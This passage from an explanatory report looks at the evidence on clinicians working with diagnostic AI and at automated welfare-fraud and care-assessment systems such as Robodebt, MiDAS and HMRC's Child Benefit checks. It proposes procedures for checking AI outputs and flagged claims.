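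According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists the probability behind each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Other researchers have tested the first idea.

### Why accurate advice may not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

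The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI's confidence was very high, but less accurate when it was low. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain, while making those who were already confident less accurate.

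Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

A made-up example shows how the second error does harm. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI's output is evidence of the same strength. If that evidence were independent, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will diagnose pneumonia in a patient who probably doesn't have it.

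A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight loses some of its benefit, but that error alone still leaves the radiologist better off than without the AI. Double counting, however, can make good advice harmful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, hospitals should send most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue for separating the roles of AI and radiologists, in an editorial described by RSNA (2025).

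This appears to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists relied on the AI too much, but the set-ups differed. Dratsch's radiologists received a single suggested grade from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's received a probability for each of several diseases. That difference could explain the results, because people can overrate a firm answer and still underrate a percentage. MASAI is easier to reconcile with Agarwal's conclusion, because its software decided by itself how many people would read each mammogram.

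### Five years of lung scans

Hospital records show how reliance on AI changes over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. If the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and marks it with an orange alert.

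Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the findings were usually right, or they may have stopped checking. It is impossible to tell which from the records, because they contain the radiologist's diagnosis and the AI's but no independent evidence of which was correct. Death rates were roughly unchanged, but they are too crude a measure to reveal a modest number of wrong diagnoses. Each radiologist was also reading almost twice as many of these scans a month as before.

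Follow-up scans are of limited help in determining whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected and the patient had another scan within 30 days, radiologists and the AI agreed that 54% of the later scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Radiologists also varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists hovered over the alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most often, at 91%. Agreement was 81% both for those who rarely looked and for those who looked at nearly half. A hospital that monitored only agreement therefore couldn't distinguish radiologists who bypass the AI from those who examine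 it closely. To tell them apart, it could have a second radiologist read a sample of the scans without seeing the AI's finding or the first radiologist's.

### Whether doctors lose skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by helping doctors find small ones.

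A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in colonoscopies done without it, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher.

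The study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they might have changed their habits instead. The patients may have differed too. Before, every patient had an ordinary colonoscopy, but afterwards fewer than half did. If staff tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have growths, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

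In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no different from the first. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate hardly changed.

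The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the final stage. AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, although they studied only six doctors.

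Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study, describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. They add that the effect, if real, could make AI look better in trials than it is, because doctors who use AI for half their patients might perform worse than usual on the other half, who serve as the comparison group.

One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), proposes that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. This seems sensible even while the dispute is unsettled, because cyber-attacks and computer failures will sometimes make the AI unavailable without warning. But switching off a tool that improves detection means worse detection for real patients, so simulation is the better place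 to start.

### Doctors and language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis can take a doctor as much thought as making one, but checking a mark that AI has placed on a scan rarely does.

Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

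The trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, addressed much the same question as Goh's and found a clear benefit, although Sánchez calls Goh's the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The two results are closer than they look, because Goh's confidence interval, from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, includes the 7-point gain of Everett's doctors who consulted the AI after answering. Everett's system was also customised for the task, while Goh's doctors had to work out for themselves how to use a general chatbot, so the design of the tool may explain some of the difference.

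In another trial, researchers deliberately put serious errors into a language model's advice. They gave six written cases to 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI. For half the doctors, the advice was wrong in three of the six cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice, even though consulting the model was optional. The training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but because every participant had completed it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

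The same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Hospitals have long used second opinions and case conferences to deal with colleagues' mistakes, and could use the same methods for AI.

All this evidence comes from written cases, and newer models are much more capable than GPT-4. Better models will give wrong advice less often, but doctors will not necessarily find that advice easier to recognise as wrong.

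### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a delay of hours in treating it matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from those records and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis-detection model on 38,455 hospital stays. As Sánchez summarises it, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff therefore had to check about eight patients for each real case it detected. Its area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

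Hospitals could use such a model for years without noticing the problem, because it shows only across many cases, as with HMRC's travel data. Missed cases are especially hard to count, since someone has to find the patients for whom no alert appeared.

Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The advice addressed one likely cause of the problem, which is that a model built on some hospitals' patients and practices may not suit another hospital. It also gave each hospital testing work that smaller ones may not have the staff to do.

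### The algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers use software to select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm using the records of 49,618 patients at an academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black. The algorithm was meant to identify the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

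The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they have less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores for the same degree of illness. In a simulation, the researchers replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, and the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted cost accurately, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A doctor checking patients one at a time would not have found it either, because each score looked plausible. The mistake was the developers' choice to predict cost, which they made long before any doctor saw a score.

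After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the result in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, about the algorithm. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify and reduce discrimination from tools that support decisions about patient care.

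### The American line between a device and decision support

In the European Union, most diagnostic software is high-risk whether or not a doctor can check it. American law treats the doctor's ability to check it as one of the tests for whether software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

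- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

In 2022 the FDA published guidance that interpreted these conditions strictly. Under that guidance, software counted as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Developers complained that this pushed them to pad a sound recommendation with options no doctor would choose. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software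 meets the other conditions. The statute has not changed, so the FDA could return to its stricter approach without Congress changing the law.

Software that reads mammograms or lung scans remains a device because it analyses images. A sepsis alarm generally does too, because staff who must act within minutes have no time to review its basis. A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's diagnosis, kidney function and a published guideline can fall outside the rules if it shows the doctor all three.

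A language model that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's notes is harder to classify. Its written reasons are a poor basis for review because they may not be what produced the suggestion. Links to the test results and guidelines behind the suggestion would better support independent review.

Supporters of the exemption argue that doctors already use textbooks and calculators without FDA approval, and that device rules would slow down useful software. This argument is persuasive when the doctor can trace the whole recommendation. But the legal test is whether a doctor can review the basis of one recommendation, and that review can miss problems that appear only across many patients. A doctor could examine every measurement behind one sepsis alert and still not learn that 88% of alerts are wrong, or read every cost figure behind one patient's score without seeing that the algorithm disadvantages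 Black patients. Software outside the device rules may reach patients before any regulator has tested it across a population, which leaves that testing to the hospital.

### What manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians must do

A device manufacturer must give evidence of the device's safety and performance to the FDA, or in Europe to the outside body that assesses it, and must define the patients and purposes the device is meant for. In the United States, the manufacturer must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Even where the law does not require it, a manufacturer should publish the share of alerts that are correct and the share of cases the software misses, state exactly what the software predicts, and warn hospitals before an update changes its behaviour. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models within it three times.

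If a device may have caused a death, a US hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer; if it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer. Before using new software, the hospital should run it on its own patients without showing clinicians the output, then compare that output with the patients' eventual diagnoses, separately for groups such as men and women or Black and white patients. It should repeat the test after each significant update. This is expensive, but the Epic case shows the risk of relying on the supplier's figures. If the hospital uses AI to justify giving each radiologist more scans, it should check that they still have time to disagree with the software.

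The clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis and must use the software only for its intended purpose and patients. Where the case allows, they should form their own view before looking at the AI's output, then consider what it could have detected that they did not. If both conclusions rest on the same shadow in the image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When the AI flags nothing, the clinician still has to search the whole image.

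Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Daniel Sokol, writing about these claims, advises clinicians to make sure they can justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons beyond the fact that the system produced it, and to record those reasons. Liability law determines who pays when both the doctor and the software were wrong.

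Like any reviewer, a clinician who disagrees with the AI should record their first judgement, the AI's output and the evidence for the final decision. In the patient's notes, they should also record the time, the software version, what would change their mind, and who will check for it and when.

For a lung scan, the note might read: "AI alert at 14:10 for possible clot, right lower lobe. Adjacent slices show the vessel filling normally; the dark area matches breathing movement. No embolism. Ward team to reassess breathing at 18:00 and request a repeat scan if worse." A colleague can check these findings against the images, and the ward team knows what to do if the radiologist is wrong.

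## Checking benefit claims for fraud and error

When software flags a benefit claim, someone has to find out whether the claimant is entitled to the money, and the agency has to decide whether to keep paying in the meantime. If the agency stops the payments after the check, it may also demand earlier ones back, which leaves the claimant with a debt and sometimes a fraud penalty.

Whether an agency checks a flagged claim before or after stopping payment determines who bears the burden of a wrong flag. If it checks first, it keeps paying some people who are not entitled and may never recover all of that money. Stopping payment first leaves entitled people without income until they prove their case, and those who never see the agency's letter may lose the benefit altogether. It also gives the agency less reason to hurry, because the claimant, rather than the agency, loses money with each week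 of delay.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australian claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the claimant's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims benefit for the other six months and correctly reports no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, this average implies that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The calculation produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

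Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who reported to the public inquiry, explains that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such earnings. Averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

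A gap between the two records was still a good reason to investigate. Staff had previously asked employers, who could supply payroll records. Robodebt instead made claimants find payslips from as far back as 2010–11. If they could not, the department used the average. This reversed the burden of proof and removed the human check that might have revealed that a student had worked for only half the year.

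The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Claimants who appealed could win, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method until 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, had not produced accurate results.

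A class action led to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. SBS reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, preferred higher benefit rates to a new compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up. But in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

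The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. Parents must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years the authority read the law to mean that a parent who could not document all of their share had to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of their share would owe €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

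In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a machine-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that staff were not told why the model had selected a case. The model used whether the applicant held Dutch nationality as an input, a practice that the Dutch data protection authority judged unlawful and discriminatory. An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once because they used a childminding agency that it suspected of fraud.

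Officials took part at every stage, but their procedures left them little room to clear anyone. Once staff labelled a parent's error as intent or gross negligence, the parent could not get an affordable repayment plan. The model affected whom the authority examined, but the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debts. Switching off the model would therefore have spared some parents a review without helping the others.

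In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim and cancelled many debts, but many of the tens of thousands of affected parents waited years for a full settlement.

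### MiDAS and fraud by default

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency combined averaging with accusations of fraud. Fraud requires proof that a claimant intended to mislead, and comparing wage records cannot prove intent. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the agency's software, MiDAS, handled these cases from October 2013 to August 2015.

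Employers reported wages quarterly. If an employer gave no weekly figures, MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13, then flagged any claimant who had drawn benefits during the quarter. It sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.

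If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose "I needed the money", even if they had denied intending to mislead. The questionnaires often reached people whose benefits had ended years earlier, and the agency kept writing to addresses after its post there had been returned.

For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. One claimant faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 because she had not answered a questionnaire on her online account. She said she had not known about it, although someone had checked the account 22 times in the meantime. Even if she had read the questionnaire and ignored it, that would not have shown she had lied about her claim. The agency overturned the finding in 2017.

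Human judgement was removed deliberately. Staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh for claimants. A contractor recommended automation to change that culture, although the staff's hesitation may have been the agency's most useful safeguard.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later review of 62,784 cases in which claimants had not appealed:

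| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the software had started the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators apparently did better than the software, though they may have received different kinds of cases. Even so, reviewers reversed almost half of their findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains much of the failure. Of the first 6,872 findings reversed in cases with some staff involvement, 72% had relied on averaged quarterly wages. The investigators had applied the software's decision rules to its figures and so repeated its mistake.

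In another 15% of those reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, which the agency could have asked about before accusing anybody.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that were wrong, and the share of claimants who owed nothing was much lower. An agency that decides separately whether someone was overpaid and whether they committed fraud can recover an overpayment without also imposing a fourfold penalty for fraud.

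It was hard to establish how many decisions the software had made. In connection with an earlier lawsuit, the agency estimated that about 14.8% might have been automatic, but its review classed 64% as resolved by computer. MiDAS logged either an employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage of a case. One man's file shows that an employee entered his old answers and opened four cases, and that they were closed under "batch" about four hours later. Another employee swore that she had decided the cases herself. An employee's name in the log shows only that they handled the file, not whether they considered the evidence.

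In 2017 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding $20.8 million. By then its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) links this rise partly to MiDAS. In January 2024 a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

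American constitutional law requires a hearing before the state cuts off welfare payments that somebody is still receiving. The four remaining claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw, had stopped receiving benefits before the accusations, and the agency had sent them notices before it collected any money. The judges held that no clearly established law covered this situation, so two supervisors were immune from the claims.

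### British Child Benefit: a good pilot and a bad rollout

Unlike the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS, HMRC began with a pilot that produced useful results. Parents can receive Child Benefit from a child's birth to age 16 without further contact with HMRC, so a family that emigrates can keep getting it for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used Home Office flight records to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

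The flight records were weak evidence. They could include a passenger who had cancelled a trip, and they missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry. Parents from Northern Ireland who returned through Dublin seemed never to have come back. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for signs of continuing work in British payroll records before they opened an enquiry.

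HMRC had only temporary staff for the 2025 rollout. It considered them too inexperienced to do the payroll check, so it moved the check to the end of the process. For travel to most European countries, it also sent people a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC didn't notice that the data now covered absences over the previous five years instead of one. As a result, some matches were absurd, such as those where a parent's apparent absence had ended before the child was born.

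| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527, before payment stopped | 5,327, after payment stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 |

In the rollout, 14,156 people (59%) lost payments although HMRC later accepted that they were eligible. Moving the payroll check explains only 5,327 of these cases. The other 8,829 people lost payments because HMRC stopped paying them before asking about their eligibility, as it had in the pilot. Of the 3,656 parents whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot, 39% turned out to be eligible, but HMRC treated the other 61% as confirmation that immediate suspension was justified.

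Other published counts measure different things. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that HMRC had confirmed only 3,673 people as eligible by 31 October 2025. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that 17,048 people's payments had resumed by the end of December, which is not the number entitled. If the counts cover the same cases, HMRC must have resumed payments to at least 2,264 people whom it later judged ineligible.

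The final figures could also be too high or too low. HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some ineligible people probably kept their payments. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,010 may include eligible parents who never read the letter.

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had a problem, but in the week beginning 20 October it still opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped at the end of the month, apologised, ran the payroll checks and restored some payments automatically. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

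When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it brought back the early payroll check and gave parents at least a month to reply before it suspended payments. It shortened the forms, asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four and added ferry and rail records. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case.

### South Africa's relief grant

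Keeping payments going does not help applicants who have never received one. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income or other grant. The state automatically checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases treated the software's decision as final. People could apply and appeal only online.

In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains the system's main fault. It could count any bank deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf, without anyone asking the applicant what the deposit was for.

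The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, although the government had estimated the grant's target group at about 18.3 million people. These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong. In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the grant's rules, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

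The ruling does not prevent an agency from looking at bank records. A deposit can be a reason to ask about income, just as an averaged wage can. The Michigan court drew the same distinction when it accepted averaging as a way to investigate overpayments but called it unfair as the sole basis for a fraud finding.

### The agencies' case

Agencies have good reasons to use these tools. HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost it £270 million in Child Benefit in 2024–25. Targeted checks burden far fewer honest people than regularly asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility would. The flawed rollout still found 9,010 ineligible claims, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million gross. Based on the pilot, HMRC had expected the whole programme to return about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the government usually asks for.

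The savings depend much less on stopping payments before checking eligibility. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week. If HMRC had kept paying every flagged claimant for another four weeks, and each had two children, the extra payments to the 9,010 ineligible claimants would have come to about £1.6 million, under 3% of the savings. HMRC could also have tried to recover that money. Stopping payments at once withheld about £2.5 million from the 14,156 eligible claimants over the same four weeks. This estimate leaves out both the value of deterrence and the cost of answering more than 22,500 telephone calls.

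The DWP makes a similar case for its reviews of Universal Credit claims. In 2026 it confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK quotes the department as saying that these reviews had already saved £1.7 billion and that its staff would always make the decisions. But most or all of that saving must have come before the trial had produced any results, so it is not evidence that the model chooses claims better than the existing method.

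The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A careful final decision would stop many wrong flags from becoming wrong refusals, but these groups would still go through more reviews, most of which find no payment error.

Whether staff really make a decision depends on the information they have. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because one employee suspended each payment and another considered the claimant's evidence. The second employee could decide independently whenever a claimant sent documents, but the first had little besides the flight match. Without the match, there would have been no reason to suspend the payment, so in practice it determined who lost money that week.

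The DWP could test its reviews by mixing randomly chosen claims into the queue without marking them, as it already does for advances. If the flagged claims contained no more errors than the random ones, the model would be useless for choosing which claims to review. If reviewers seemed to find more errors in the flagged claims, a second team should recheck a sample of both without knowing which were which, in case the reviewers had guessed which claims were flagged and searched them harder.

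### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures from the start. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and selected which ones to investigate, a choice caseworkers had previously made. The city left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, paid for an outside review and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients. The council opposed the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together in 2025.

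Although the model did not use nationality, in the first tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, probably because other characteristics carried some of the same information. The developers largely removed the difference by giving different weights to the past cases from which the model had learned.

The city then tried the corrected model on new applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation but was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project and went back to selection by caseworkers.

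Supporters of such models can fairly reply that caseworkers are biased too, and that a model's biases can at least be measured and corrected. Amsterdam's experience supports the claim about caseworkers better than the claim about models, because the correction to its model worked on old cases and failed on new ones. Although careful design did not produce a fair model, the city protected applicants by measuring the model against its existing staff and being willing to stop when the results were poor. HMRC, by contrast, got good results from its pilot and then changed the process without testing it again.

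### A procedure for checking a flagged claim

The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a family that took a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, flying out of Heathrow and back into it. In 2025 the father received a 12-page form and a letter saying that HMRC had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. A better procedure for a case like his would have four stages.

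1. Verify the match. The officer confirms that both records concern the same person and the same period, then looks for evidence the agency already holds. A departure without a return may be only a gap in the travel data. If payroll records show that the father has been working in Britain ever since, the officer closes the case and he never hears about it. For earnings, the officer gets the actual weekly or fortnightly figures from the employer.

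2. Ask the claimant about the specific discrepancy. The letter might say: "We have a record of your flight to Vienna in 2023 but not of your return. Please tell us when you came back." The claimant should be able to answer by telephone, online or by post. If there is no reply, the officer checks the address and tries another way to reach them. Silence may eventually justify suspending a payment, but it is not evidence of fraud.

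3. Keep paying meanwhile, with a date by which the officer must decide. There are exceptions, such as a claimant who has told another department that they have emigrated, or clear signs that someone is using a stolen identity. In those cases the officer should suspend the payment because of that separate evidence, and record it. For new applicants, the time limit in the one-way rule does the same job.

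4. Have a named officer decide three questions in turn: whether the claimant was entitled, how much the agency overpaid, and whether the claimant meant to deceive it. The officer needs authority to close the case without a manager's approval, and should cite evidence other than the match for each finding. If the father had moved abroad and honestly misunderstood the rules, HMRC could stop the benefit and agree a repayment plan with him, without accusing him of fraud.

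## Assessing care needs and risks to children

An officer checking a flagged benefit claim is usually trying to establish a fact, such as whether a parent still lives in Britain. Someone deciding how much care an older person needs, or whether a child is safe at home, has to weigh many circumstances, including illness, housing, money and who else can help. No single document settles the question, and two competent professionals may answer it differently. Australia responded to such disagreement by removing its assessors' power to depart from an algorithm, while Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its staff an algorithm and let them overrule it.

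### From an interview to a funding level

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who want subsidised help at home have gone through a programme called Support at Home. An assessor interviews them and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care* guidance, the interview covers the reason for the assessment, the support the person already has, their health and how well they function. The tool also contains 11 clinically validated tests, including ones for memory, mobility and depression, and the assessor chooses which to use based on the person's circumstances.

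Two algorithms then process the answers. One assigns a funding level, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. The other assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the help arrives. Over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

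The algorithms follow rules that people wrote. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* traces the funding rules to section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the department says it knows of no AI in the assessments. The AI Act would therefore probably not cover a similar system used by an EU agency.

Ideally, the rules would be based on data about how much care people with different needs received and how well they did on it. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a commentary, says there is no public evidence that anyone collected such data. Experts instead estimated from the answers how much support a person would need. The commentary adds that the errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, but they do not necessarily compound, because independent errors partly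 cancel out when scores are added together. Near the boundary between two levels, though, even a small error can move a person up or down a level, which changes their funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

In *Senate Speech* (Scarr), a senator described a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more support and was assessed as needing less. The senator did not explain what went wrong. Questions about what the person could do at the time may have understated the needs of someone whose illness was steadily getting worse.

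### How assessors lost the override

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tested the questionnaire on 22,002 people in 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include that review. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside ordinary funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system could perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also found that under 3% of participants had taken the tests for incontinence or for depression in old age, probably because few met the criteria, so there was little data about people with those problems.

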